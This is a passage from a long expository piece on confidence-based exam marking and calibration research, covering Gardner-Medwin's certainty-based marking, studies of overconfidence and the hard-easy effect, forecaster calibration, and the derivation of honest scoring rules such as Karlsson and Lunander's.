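The adjustment removes the penalty for poor calibration but still rewards discrimination. The examiner would re-mark all of C's answers at level 1, raising C's score from −60 to 60, the same as A's. B would still have 132.

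### Why the marks became more reliable

An exam is reliable if students would get similar scores on another set of questions. To test this, Gardner-Medwin split each exam into odd- and even-numbered questions and correlated the students' scores on the two halves. He did this for ordinary scores, which count right answers, and for certainty-based scores.

| Score on one half | Score on the other half | Correlation, whole class | Correlation, bottom third |
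|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.814 | 0.428 |
| Certainty-based | Ordinary | 0.829 | 0.460 |
| Certainty-based | Certainty-based | 0.859 | 0.560 |

The improvement was largest in the bottom third of the class, where examiners have to decide who passes. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently an exam's questions test the same thing, rose from 0.887 to 0.924.

Gardner-Medwin (2013), in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, reanalysed the 17 exams and found that a score combining accuracy with a bonus for good use of the certainty levels was as reliable as an ordinary score from an exam with 57% more questions. Ten years earlier, in *Dissemination of confidence-based assessment*, Gardner-Medwin had claimed a larger gain: certainty-based marking needed only about half as many questions for the same reliability, which is equivalent to adding about 100% more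 questions to an ordinary exam.

He attributes this to the scheme giving less weight to uncertain answers, which depend more on luck. Suppose one student knows 60 of 100 true/false answers and guesses the other 40, while another knows 50 and guesses 50. On an ordinary exam they score 80 and 75 on average. Luck typically moves each score by 3 or 4 marks, so the weaker student will come out ahead about one time in eight. With certainty-based marking, both use level 3 for what they know and level 1 for their guesses, and they score 200 and 175 on average. A guess still earns either 1 or 0, so luck moves the scores by the same 3 or 4 marks, but the gap between the students grows from 5 marks to 25, and the weaker student will almost never come out ahead.

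Real exams gain much less than this because most knowledge isn't all or nothing. A student who is 85% sure should choose level 3 and will then either gain 3 marks or lose 6, so luck has a large effect on the mark for that question.

Certainty-based scores on one half of an exam predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than ordinary scores did (middle row of the table). Gardner-Medwin uses this result to answer the objection that certainty-based scores might be more consistent only because they measure something else that is also consistent, such as skill at using the levels. The number of right answers doesn't depend on the levels students choose.

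If the two kinds of score measured exactly the same ability and differed only in how noisy they were, the correlation between them should be about $\sqrt{0.814 \times 0.859} \approx 0.836$, by a standard correction for noise. The actual correlation was 0.829, so for the class as a whole the gain seems to come almost entirely from measuring knowledge with less noise. In the bottom third, the expected correlation is 0.490 and the actual one 0.460, so a separate skill could account for more of the gain there. Gardner-Medwin accepts that some of the improvement reflects differences in how well students handle confidence.

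There are two reasons for caution. First, he analysed the adjusted scores, from which he had already removed much of the effect of overconfidence and underconfidence. Second, in at least six of the exams the questions came in groups of five on related topics, so the odd and even halves covered much the same material. A correlation between exams on different topics would probably be lower under either kind of marking.

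If the total mostly measures knowledge, a teacher can use the bonus in the 2013 reanalysis to see self-knowledge separately. The bonus compares a student's average mark with what they would have earned by using the level that suits their overall accuracy for every answer. A student with 80% of answers right would have earned $4 \times 0.8 - 2 = 1.2$ marks per question. If they actually averaged 1.5, the difference is 0.3, and a tenth of that adds 3 percentage points to their 80%, for a final score of 83%. Gardner-Medwin chose one tenth because it made the final score most reliable. By the same formula, A would get 60%, B 67.2% and C 48%.

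The bonus was typically 2 to 5 points in exams but often negative in online practice, where students still confidently held misconceptions.

### Boldness, personality and gender

Researchers had been asking for decades whether a confidence mark partly measures the student's personality. Koevoets-Beach, Kurdi and Balabanoff write in *Considerations for Designing Measures of Confidence* that studies in the 1930s found, as Gardner-Medwin later did, that weighting answers by confidence made tests more reliable. They add that other researchers soon began linking test takers' confidence to their personalities. In 1971 Hansen found that people tend to be certain or uncertain by character, to a degree that their knowledge can't fully explain. Jacobs concluded in the same year that such differences threaten the validity of confidence-weighted scores.

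Echternacht reviewed the field at this point in *The Use of Confidence Testing in Objective Tests* (1972). The 1971 version traces forty years of methods and groups exams that ask for probabilities with simpler schemes that weight answers by confidence. These methods differ a lot in what they reward. As Gardner-Medwin points out, some schemes gave students a reason to exaggerate their confidence, and those schemes would have favoured bold students even if everyone had understood the marking. But the effect Hansen found comes from the people taking the exam, so a better marking scheme doesn't remove it. Koevoets-Beach and colleagues report that confidence-weighted scoring declined and that researchers turned to confidence ratings to study how well learners monitor their own knowledge.

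Under the UCL marks, boldness doesn't raise a student's marks on average, but differences in temperament can still give two students with the same knowledge different marks. A bold student who uses level 3 when 60% sure can expect to score 1.2 marks less than with the best choice, as can a timid student who uses level 1 when 90% sure.

The worry about gender comes partly from exams that deduct marks for wrong answers and give nothing for blanks. In *Assessing engineering students with multiple choice exams*, De Laet (2016) notes that such exams disadvantage students who dislike risk, and that some studies have found that women leave more questions blank. With certainty-based marking, students don't have to leave a question blank to avoid losing marks, but the same caution could lead them to choose a lower certainty level.

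Gardner-Medwin looked for this in the answers of 190 women and 141 men, who had each answered 500 exam questions and, on average, about 1,000 practice questions. Women and men did not differ significantly in the share of right answers at any level, in practice or in exams. If women had been understating their certainty, more of their level 1 and level 2 answers should have been right. The relationship between certainty-based scores and accuracy was also almost identical across ethnic groups. An average could hide a small difference in where people draw the line between levels, but probably not a large one.

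Gardner-Medwin's study-session data from the 1990s show why a simple count of confident answers is misleading. Men chose level 3 for 58% of questions and women for 31%. But men also got more questions right, 71% against 64%, and level 3 answers were correct 82% of the time for men and 85% for women. He therefore attributes most of the difference in level 3 use to knowledge. The data came from a small group of volunteers, with 77 sessions by men and 30 by women. Men accounted for 14 of the 15 most overconfident sessions.

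*Certainty-Based Self-Assessment in Higher Education* (2024) also found no gender differences among 258 students who used certainty levels for self-assessment during one semester. They were not sitting a formal exam, where one would expect caution to matter most.

The best independent evidence for the objection comes from a Belgian study, *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items* (Wu, Vanerum and colleagues, 2021), of 334 first-year physiotherapy students who took six multiple-choice exams with certainty levels. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each student's chance of getting each question right, then compared it with the certainty level the student chose. Students' attitudes to risk affected their choices. They tended to understate their certainty when they were likely to be right and to overstate it when they were unlikely to be right.

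Some of this may not be about risk. A model has no information about which topics a student revised, so the student's own estimate may be more accurate than the model's. Even so, I think Wu and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that students choose the level with the highest expected mark. The results are also compatible with Gardner-Medwin's data on gender, because a scheme can disadvantage timid students of both sexes without favouring men or women on average.

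Gardner-Medwin's other reply is that bad calibration is a serious handicap for a doctor, so students should find out if they have it and correct it with practice. This is a good argument for using the levels while studying, but a weaker one for letting calibration affect a mark in physiology. He largely concedes this by adjusting the exam scores.

### Whether students learn more

The scheme began as a way to improve studying, but most of the evidence from UCL on whether it does comes from students' own reports. In a 1998 evaluation, 67% of students rated it useful or very useful, and some said that it stopped them from rushing or showed them how well they understood a topic.

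An experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested learning directly, but with a different format. Sparck, Bjork and Bjork (2016), in *On the learning benefits of confidence-weighted testing*, had 150 undergraduates read passages about Saturn and Yellowstone National Park. After each passage, one group took an ordinary multiple-choice test, another took a confidence-weighted test, and a third played Tetris. Each confidence-weighted question had three options at the corners of a triangle, and students could mark a corner or a point between two corners. They gained 3 points for confidently choosing the right answer and lost 10 for confidently choosing a wrong one.

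Everyone then answered new questions without any options. The right answers had appeared as wrong options in the tests that two of the groups had taken earlier. For example, someone who had seen Castle Geyser as a wrong answer to a question about the tallest geyser in Yellowstone might now be asked for the oldest, which is Castle Geyser. The confidence-weighted group did better than the ordinary test group, and confidence weighting also helped in a second experiment. Sparck and colleagues think that weighing the options against one another makes students recall why the wrong ones are wrong.

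The final test in the first experiment came only minutes after the practice, so it is weak evidence of what students would remember at the end of a course. True/false questions also don't list competing options, so the UCL exams may not have this benefit.

In *Certainty-based marking in multiple-choice assessments in physiology* (2025), a study from Manipal in India, 195 first-year medical students answered 15 multiple-choice questions and rated their certainty in each answer, before and after a small-group teaching session. The researchers built the test by describing it to Claude 3.5, an AI assistant. Both performance and measures of certainty improved, but the students had just been taught the subject, so the improvement doesn't show that the certainty levels helped.

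### Why few teachers use it

Gardner-Medwin finds it puzzling that students take to the scheme so readily while so few teachers adopt it. In *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, Gardner-Medwin and Curtin (2006) report that students at more than 30 British universities had used the online exercises and that conference audiences were usually enthusiastic, but that staff elsewhere had been slow to adopt the scheme.

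One reason is worry about personality and gender, and another is the view that exams should test only whether students produce the right answer. Gardner-Medwin responds that a lucky guess is not knowledge, and that a firm misconception is far worse than admitted ignorance. Some teachers also think the scheme aims to boost students' self-confidence, although it may well lower that confidence when students discover they were relying on hunches.

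The marks also look discouraging, because a student who answers 80% of questions correctly typically gets only about half the maximum. Gardner-Medwin therefore proposed adding a bonus to the percentage of correct answers instead.

Moodle, a widely used online course system, supports the scheme somewhat awkwardly. Its guide advises using the scheme only for questions with a single response, and teachers must put questions with and without certainty levels in separate quizzes. Since version 2.6, they have also needed a plugin to see the certainty data in grade reports. The gradebook treats each question as worth one mark, so a perfect script scores 300%, and unless an administrator changes a setting, most students may appear to have scored 100%.

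Teachers also have to give students practice before the exam. At UCL and Imperial, students tended to be overconfident on practice tests with several options per question, perhaps because they correctly ruled out some options and then felt too sure of their choice between the remaining two or three. Reusing old questions also becomes a bigger problem, because students who have seen the answer before have good reason to choose level 3.

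## General-knowledge quizzes and whether people who know more judge themselves better

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, psychologists in Oregon, published *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* Most of their participants were student volunteers who, unlike the medical students in London, had no training in stating their confidence. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips had already described the experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), a review for the US Defense Department's research agency.

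A typical question was whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Participants chose an answer and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%, as in the Cambridge quiz. Psychologists call this the half-range method.

### How to read a calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the share of correct answers at each level of stated confidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise the typical results of earlier quizzes of this kind.

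| Stated confidence | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | about 75% |
| 100% | about 80% |

On a graph of accuracy against confidence, a perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. The points in the table fall 10, 15 and 20 percentage points below it, so people were overconfident, most of all when they said they were certain. They seem to have really felt certain, because they were willing to bet money on those answers.

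The slope of the curve is a rough guide to discrimination. Here accuracy rises by 20 points while confidence rises by 30, so the more confident answers were correct more often, though by less than people thought. A flat curve would mean no discrimination.

A curve can also look good or bad by chance. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe someone who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. In preliminary simulations, she had up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated on a test of 100 questions.

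Researchers usually pool many people's answers to get more data, but this doesn't help if everyone answers the same few misleading questions. If most people wrongly think potatoes come from Ireland rather than Bolivia, asking a thousand of them only makes the same error look more certain.

### What happened as people knew more

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff started with tasks on which people knew almost nothing. Some participants looked at small drawings and guessed whether a European or an Asian child had made them. Others looked at stock charts and guessed whether each price would be higher or lower three weeks later. The first group got 53% right and the second 47%, which is close to chance, and neither showed any sign of calibration.

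In another experiment, a little knowledge improved calibration. Participants studied ten samples of handwriting and then judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten new ones. Those who studied labeled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who studied unlabeled samples, who got 51% right.

More knowledge did not keep improving calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave a quiz to 50 graduate students in psychology and compared the students who knew most with those who knew least, on easy and hard questions. The best students were substantially underconfident on the easy questions, with an average confidence of 86%. The worst students were substantially overconfident on the hard questions, with an average confidence of 68%. In the other two cases, average confidence was about equally close to accuracy. The worst students got 85% of the easy questions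 right with an average confidence of 82%, and the best students got 69% of the hard questions right with an average confidence of 71%.

This pattern is called the *hard-easy effect*. People are overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's two-option quizzes, people switched from overconfidence to underconfidence when they got about 75% right. Across 16 of their experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People noticed when questions were harder (the correlation between accuracy and confidence was 0.91), but they didn't adjust their confidence enough.

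Lichtenstein and Fischhoff checked whether mixing hard and easy questions in one quiz had confused people. They gave 48 new participants a test of 50 hard questions and 45 others a test of 50 easy ones. The results were essentially the same as before.

They also tested whether experts know the limits of their knowledge better because they have thought more about their subject. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on both, and their calibration was no better in their own field. On questions that were equally difficult for each group, graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than the usual volunteers. So knowing more improves calibration when people go from knowing nothing to knowing something, but after that calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are for them.

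A later study, *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, reports more favorable results for experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. They were generally less overconfident than nonexperts and more confident in their right answers. But their discrimination, measured by the term from Murphy's decomposition, was about as low as the nonexperts', and they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as nonexperts were.

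### Tricky questions

In the early 1990s several psychologists argued that much of this overconfidence came from the quizzes. People often answer such questions from clues. For example, New York has colder winters than Rome, which suggests that it is farther north, but it is slightly farther south. If climate usually gives the right answer, it is sensible to rely on it and to be fairly confident in the result. But quiz writers like surprising facts, so they pick too many questions on which the usual clues fail. The absinthe question may be one of these. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, many people confuse absinthe with amethyst, a precious stone.

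To avoid this bias, Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew their questions at random from a defined set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. People got 72% of the city questions right and showed almost no overconfidence. They got 53% right on an ordinary general-knowledge quiz. Griffin and Tversky replied in 1992 that the city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference in overconfidence.

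*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) collected enough results to test this reply. Each sample in the table is a separate group of people answering two-option questions.

| How researchers chose the questions | Samples | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a defined set | 35 | 73% | 72% | 1 point |
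| Some other way, or without a clear description | 95 | 73% | 64% | 9 points |

People were equally confident on the specially chosen questions and the random ones, but they got fewer of the chosen ones right. Griffin and Tversky objected that this difference in difficulty could explain the difference in overconfidence. To test this, Juslin and colleagues compared samples of each kind with the same share of right answers, using only samples below 70%. Both kinds averaged 65% right, but overconfidence was 10 points on the chosen questions and 5 on the random ones, so difficulty can't explain the whole difference. People were still somewhat overconfident on the hard random questions, though, which nobody had picked to mislead them.

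### Random error

The hard-easy effect can also appear when people have no bias in how they judge their knowledge. Suppose someone guesses on every question of a hard test and knows they are guessing. They use the scale carelessly, writing 50% half the time and 60% the other half. They can't err in the other direction, because the scale stops at 50%. Their average confidence is 55% and their accuracy is 50%, so they look overconfident by 5 points. If the same person knows every answer on an easy test but writes 100% half the time and 90% the other half, they look underconfident by 5 points.

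A second source of error is luck in which questions come up. Suppose someone would get 75% right in the long run and always reports 75% confidence. On a test where they happen to get 70% right, they look overconfident by 5 points, and on one where they get 80% right, they look underconfident by 5 points. The researcher then labels the first test "hard" and the second "easy" and finds a hard-easy effect, because they used accuracy both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence.

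Let $a$ be the share right on a test and $c$ the average confidence, so that overconfidence is $c - a$. If a researcher draws the best straight line relating overconfidence to accuracy across many tests, its slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,\,c-a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} - 1$$

Overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, falls as accuracy rises unless confidence rises by at least one point for every point of accuracy. This fall is the hard-easy effect, and anything that weakens the link between confidence and accuracy will produce it, including bias, carelessness or luck. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the exact conditions and concluded that all types of judges show the effect in almost all cases, so finding it reveals very little about how people think.

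Juslin and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of error from 17 of their own samples that used randomly chosen questions. They estimated how carelessly people used the scale, and they split the questions in two, using one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. Before these corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by 2.0 points, plus or minus 2.7. That is not significantly different from zero, but the data are also compatible with a rise of 4.7 points, which would be a large effect. Juslin and colleagues advise caution because each correction relies on assumptions, and errors in them can add up.

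These corrections matter most to psychologists who want to know whether people have a built-in tendency to overrate their knowledge. They matter less to someone who has to use the answers, because that person sees the uncorrected confidence ratings, including the careless ones. If a test taker writes 60% beside a pure guess, the reader will trust the answer too much, whatever the reason for the 60%.

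Overconfidence also looks worse when people give ranges instead of choosing between two options. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that when people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, it fell outside 20 to 50% of the time. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence in such tasks to random error combined with the format, and a modest part to people staying too close to their first guess.

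### Why weather forecasters did better

Weather forecasters have stated their confidence in their predictions for over a century. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had marked by confidence. Those marked almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, those marked normal 93.8% and those marked doubtful 78.7%.

The US Weather Bureau collected much more data from across the country in 1967 and 1968. For the first period after each forecast, the stated chance of rain differed from the actual frequency by an average of only 3 percentage points. For the third period, the average difference was still only 5 points.

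Forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle did less well. Murphy and Winkler studied 7,188 of their forecasts and found that the stated chances of rain were too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that such forecasters may have been hedging, since people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they don't need. Murphy thought the Weather Bureau's figures gave a better picture of forecasters' abilities, because they came from real forecasts by people who had gained experience with probabilities.

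Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, then make the same kind of prediction again. This feedback could matter, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. People who know the outcome of every earlier event before they state the next probability should always expect to be well calibrated. Without this feedback, people predicting events of a similar kind should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

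Exam questions often aren't independent. Suppose ten questions depend on one formula that a student is 80% sure of remembering correctly. The student honestly writes 80% beside all ten answers, and will either get them all right and look underconfident or get them all wrong and look overconfident.

Forecasters differ from quiz takers in more than feedback, so comparing the two groups can't show how much feedback contributes. Forecasters are also experts, and nobody chooses the days to trick them. They could even be well calibrated without much skill if they always stated how often it usually rains, much as A wrote 60% beside every answer.

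Measured calibration also depends on what counts as a correct forecast. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, gave chances of rain for six-hour and twelve-hour periods, and it wasn't clear whether a trace of rain should count. If it counted, their six-hour probabilities were very well calibrated and their twelve-hour probabilities were too low. If it didn't, their six-hour probabilities were too high and their twelve-hour probabilities were very well calibrated. Similarly, an examiner who is strict about partly correct answers can make the same test takers look overconfident.

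### What training changed

Training experiments give a more direct test of feedback. In 1958 Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their calibration curves after each of five sessions. By the fifth day, 13 of the 14 participants had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than on the first, and the average gap had shrunk by 48%. The average gap grew by 36% among six people who saw only a tally of their responses.

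In a 1962 study, Oskamp compared training people in calibration with teaching them the subject. Psychology undergraduates looked at personality-test results from hospital patients and judged whether each patient was there for psychiatric or medical reasons. One group of students then learned simple rules for telling the patients apart, while the other received feedback on their calibration and advice on improving it.

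| Training | Share right, before and after | Average confidence, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the subject | 67% → 73% | 78% → 78% | 0.17 → 0.10 |
| In calibration | 68% → 68% | 78% → 74% | 0.15 → 0.11 |

The students who learned the subject improved their calibration at least as much as those trained in calibration. Their average confidence stayed the same, but their accuracy rose closer to it. An examiner who looked only at calibration error might have concluded that they had become less confident.

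Such gains sometimes carried over to other tasks. In an experiment by Adams and Adams, eight people who received feedback while judging coloured dots, general statements and weights were then better calibrated on word pairs than eight people who had received none. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people eleven sessions of 200 questions each and found that almost all the learning came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. A second experiment with three sessions had much the same result. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some of the tasks.

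People may also simply learn to give lower confidence ratings. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) observe in *Categorical Confidence* that few methods reduce overconfidence, and that people may just be learning from those methods which way to shift their ratings. Someone who learns to write 80% instead of 95% becomes better calibrated on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones, and no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

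### Comparing exams of different difficulty

Calibration therefore depends on both the people taking an exam and the questions in it. Suppose a class gets 65% right on its first exam, with an average confidence of 71%. The teacher spends a term warning students about overconfidence and then sets an easier exam, on which they get 80% right with an average confidence of 77%. The class has gone from 6 points of overconfidence to 3 points of underconfidence. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, average confidence varied less than half as much as accuracy did, so the easier questions alone could well explain this change, and the teacher can't conclude from it that the warnings worked.

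The teacher could avoid this mistake by giving each random half of the class a different set of questions at the start of term and swapping the sets at the end. Each set would then appear equally often before and after the warnings. But students may also know more about the subject by the end of term, and Oskamp's results show that this alone can improve calibration. To separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of learning, the teacher would need another class that received the same lessons without the warnings, or a measure of self-knowledge that corrects for accuracy.

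The same caution applies to individual confidences. In the general-knowledge quizzes, people who claimed to be certain were right about 80% of the time. In a 1974 study by Sieber, students taking a four-option exam in a college course put 100% on one option for 77% of the questions, and 98.7% of those answers were right. A reader who treated "certain" as 80% because of the quizzes would have wasted a lot of time checking those answers.

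## A university exam that scores knowledge and self-awareness separately

In a basic statistics course at Örebro University in Sweden, 126 students sat a test that gave them separate scores for knowledge and self-awareness. Karlsson and Lunander (2025) derive its scoring rule and report the results in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*. Each of the 20 questions had four options. Students chose one and wrote a confidence between 25% and 100% beside it, or left the question blank for 0 marks.

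### A mark equal to the confidence

A student who answers correctly earns her stated confidence as a mark, so a correct answer at 70% confidence earns 0.70. Two requirements determine the penalty for a wrong answer. Stating her true confidence must give a student her highest expected mark, and a student who knows nothing and admits it must have an expected mark of 0.

Let $x$ be the stated confidence, $p$ the chance that the answer is right, and $f(x)$ the mark for a wrong answer. The expected mark is $px + (1-p)f(x)$. If honesty is best, a small change in $x$ can't help when $x = p$, so

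$$p + (1-p)f'(p) = 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad f'(x) = -\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Integrating gives $f(x) = x + \ln(1-x) + C$. A blind guess among $k$ options has a $1/k$ chance of being right, so the second requirement gives $C = \ln\frac{k}{k-1} - \frac{1}{k-1}$, which is about −0.046 for four options.

| Stated confidence | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark if the confidence is accurate |
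|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −0.86 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.45 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.66 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −5.00 | 1.00 |

The formula gives minus infinity for a wrong answer at 100%, the same problem Bickel's students faced at 0%. Karlsson and Lunander replaced it with −5, the mildest whole-number penalty under which someone who is 99% sure still does best by writing 99%.

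Overconfidence loses a student far more marks than underconfidence. A student with a 70% chance of being right scores an average of 0.33 marks if she writes a confidence of 70% and 0.23 if she writes 40%, but −0.80 if she writes 100%.

The rule also rewards knowledge differently from an ordinary exam. With the usual deduction of a third of a mark for a wrong answer, each extra percentage point of certainty adds the same amount to the expected mark. Under this rule, going from 25% to 26% adds about 0.003 marks and going from 99% to 100% adds about 0.06, so an examiner who adopts it should want to reward gains near certainty much more than gains near guessing.

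### Splitting the total

To separate knowledge from self-awareness, Karlsson and Lunander estimate how often each student is really right at each stated confidence. For every student they fit a curve of the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

A perfectly calibrated student has $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 1$. If $\beta_1$ is below 1, the student's accuracy varies less than her confidence does.

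Suppose the curve shows that a student's answers at 85% confidence are right only 70% of the time. Each of those answers earned 0.85 if right and −1.09 if wrong. If she had written 70%, each would have earned 0.70 if right and −0.55 if wrong. Re-marking all her answers this way gives her *reachable score*, the total she would have earned with accurate confidences. Her *self-awareness score* is her actual total minus her reachable score, so if her total is 6.2 and her reachable score is 8.5, her self-awareness score is −2.3.

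This works well for A and C from the first section. If each gets 12 of 20 four-option questions right, A earns 4.3 marks by writing 60% beside every answer, and C earns −5.3 by writing 95%. Both have a reachable score of 4.3, so C's self-awareness score is −9.6.

Another student, D, also gets 12 right. D writes 90% beside ten answers, of which nine are right, and 30% beside the other ten, of which three are right. D is as well calibrated as A and much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet both have a self-awareness score of 0. D's skill appears in the reachable score of 6.8, which Karlsson and Lunander describe as knowledge about the course.

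This has some merit, because D does know half of the material well. But the self-awareness score measures only calibration, so a teacher who wants to measure discrimination has to extract it from the reachable score. One way is to calculate what each student would earn by writing their overall accuracy beside every answer, much as Siegert does for the Brier score.

| Student | Marks for accuracy alone | Added by discrimination | Lost through poor calibration | Total |
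|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| C | 4.3 | 0 | −9.6 | −5.3 |
| D | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.8 |

### What the students did

The test took place in a lab session, and 90% of the students registered for the course came. Students earned bonus points for the final exam, from 5 for the top fifth of the class down to 1 for the bottom fifth. The teacher spent 15 minutes explaining the rule, handed out a table of penalties and told the students that accurate confidences would give the best expected score.

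Most students judged their own knowledge quite well. The median student's average confidence was 1 percentage point above the share of her answers that were right. At the extremes, one student was overconfident by 49 points and another was underconfident by 28.

| | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −41.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 17.3 |
| Reachable score | 0.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 17.3 |
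| Self-awareness score | −41.7 | −2.7 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

A student who is 61% sure of every answer, and gets 61% of them right, can expect a total of at most 4.5 out of 20, so a median of 4.5 is not as bad as it looks.

Some of the loss in the bottom row is luck. Suppose a student writes 60% beside all 20 answers and really has a 60% chance on each. If she gets only 10 right, 50% would have been the best number to write, and she seems to have lost 0.2 marks. If she gets 14 right, 70% would have been best, and she seems to have lost 0.3. Luck in either direction lowers her self-awareness score because the researchers fit each curve to the same answers they re-mark. By a standard large-sample approximation, a perfectly calibrated student in this class would lose about 0.65 marks on average from fitting two parameters this way. So luck could explain much of the median loss of 1.1, though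 not a loss of 41.7. Karlsson and Lunander warn that each curve rests on at most 20 answers and may not apply to other topics.

Students with higher reachable scores tended to have higher self-awareness scores, though the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.33. Karlsson and Lunander conclude that people who know more also know more about what they know, but the marking could produce such a correlation by itself. Suppose two students write 75% beside every answer. The one who gets 75% right loses nothing, and the one who gets 55% right loses about 1.3 marks, even though neither has shown more insight than the other. This is the hard-easy effect again, and the heavy penalty for overconfidence means weaker students lose more marks to it.

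The same problem affects the comparison between men and women. Women were more overconfident at high confidence levels, contrary to most earlier findings, but they also had lower reachable scores (a median of 4.6, against 7.0 for men). Karlsson and Lunander say the result might have been different if they had accounted for this.

The typical student was overconfident when she stated a high confidence and underconfident when she stated a low one. Wu and colleagues had found that Belgian students understated their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstated it when they were unlikely to be. Karlsson and Lunander think these results conflict and suggest that the reason may be that their own test had no pass mark. But the two studies grouped the answers differently, one by stated confidence and the other by estimated chance of being right, and carelessness alone could produce both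 results. Careless students will mark 95% on some answers that deserve 80%, which looks like overconfidence in the first grouping, and 80% on some that deserve 95%, which looks like underconfidence in the second.

The test also had cutoffs in effect, since each boundary between fifths works like a small pass mark. A student in the bottom fifth gets 1 bonus point whether he scores 0 or −40, so one who expects to finish there loses nothing by writing 100% for every answer and hoping to be right. This may explain some of the worst totals. These students had just studied probability and expected value, so other classes may find the rule harder to use.

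### Why self-awareness can't be the only thing that pays

The bonus depended on the total, not the self-awareness score. If only self-awareness had counted, a student could have achieved perfect calibration, apart from luck, by marking options at random without reading the questions and writing 25% beside each.

Using the Brier score alone to mark students is worse, because it rewards the deliberately wrong answers described in the first section. Suppose a student thinks that one option has a 60% chance of being right, another has 40%, and the other two are certainly false. She can choose any of them and report her confidence honestly, but she expects the best Brier score from choosing a false option and reporting 0%. The last column of the table shows a corrected score, which adds a mark for being right.

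| Option chosen | Honest confidence | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected repaired score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Second most likely | 40% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Known to be false | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score rewards certainty about whether an answer is right, and it is easiest to be certain about an obviously wrong answer. A student who reports their confidence accurately can also expect the same score whether they choose an option that is 60% likely to be right or one that is 40% likely.

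To calculate the repaired score, let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ now be the stated confidence. The score is

$$y - (p-y)^2$$

A right answer earns $2p - p^2$ and a wrong one $-p^2$. If the answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is

$$q - \left[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right] = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

Misreporting still lowers the expected score by $(p-q)^2$. An honest student has an expected score of $q^2$, which grows with $q$, so the most likely answer is now the best one to give.

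The mark for a correct answer has to be large enough that students score best by giving the answer they think most likely. If the mark is $w$ instead of 1, a student who honestly reports a chance $q$ of being right expects a score of $q^2 - (1-w)q$, which is below zero whenever $q$ is between 0 and $1-w$. With $w = 0.5$, a student whose best guess has a 40% chance of being right expects −0.04 from giving it and 0 from giving an answer she knows is false. With four options, any $w$ above 2/3 makes the most likely answer score best for every student, because a student who rules out one option must give at least one of the others a chance of 1/3 or more. When students write their own answers, even their best guess may have only a tiny chance of being right, so $w$ has to be at least 1.

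The Örebro rule has the same safeguard, because an honest student's expected mark rises steadily as her confidence goes from 25% to 100%. A student who deliberately chooses a false option can't state a confidence below 25%, so she loses at least 0.08 marks. According to Karlsson and Lunander, Boldt had derived a quadratic rule in 1971 under which students do best by reporting their confidence honestly, and knowing more always raises their expected mark.

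### When rewarding confidence leaves the choice alone

In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) work out when this kind of repair is possible. They call a question *incentivizable* if some payment scheme makes the truth people's only best report without changing their best choices, whatever they believe.

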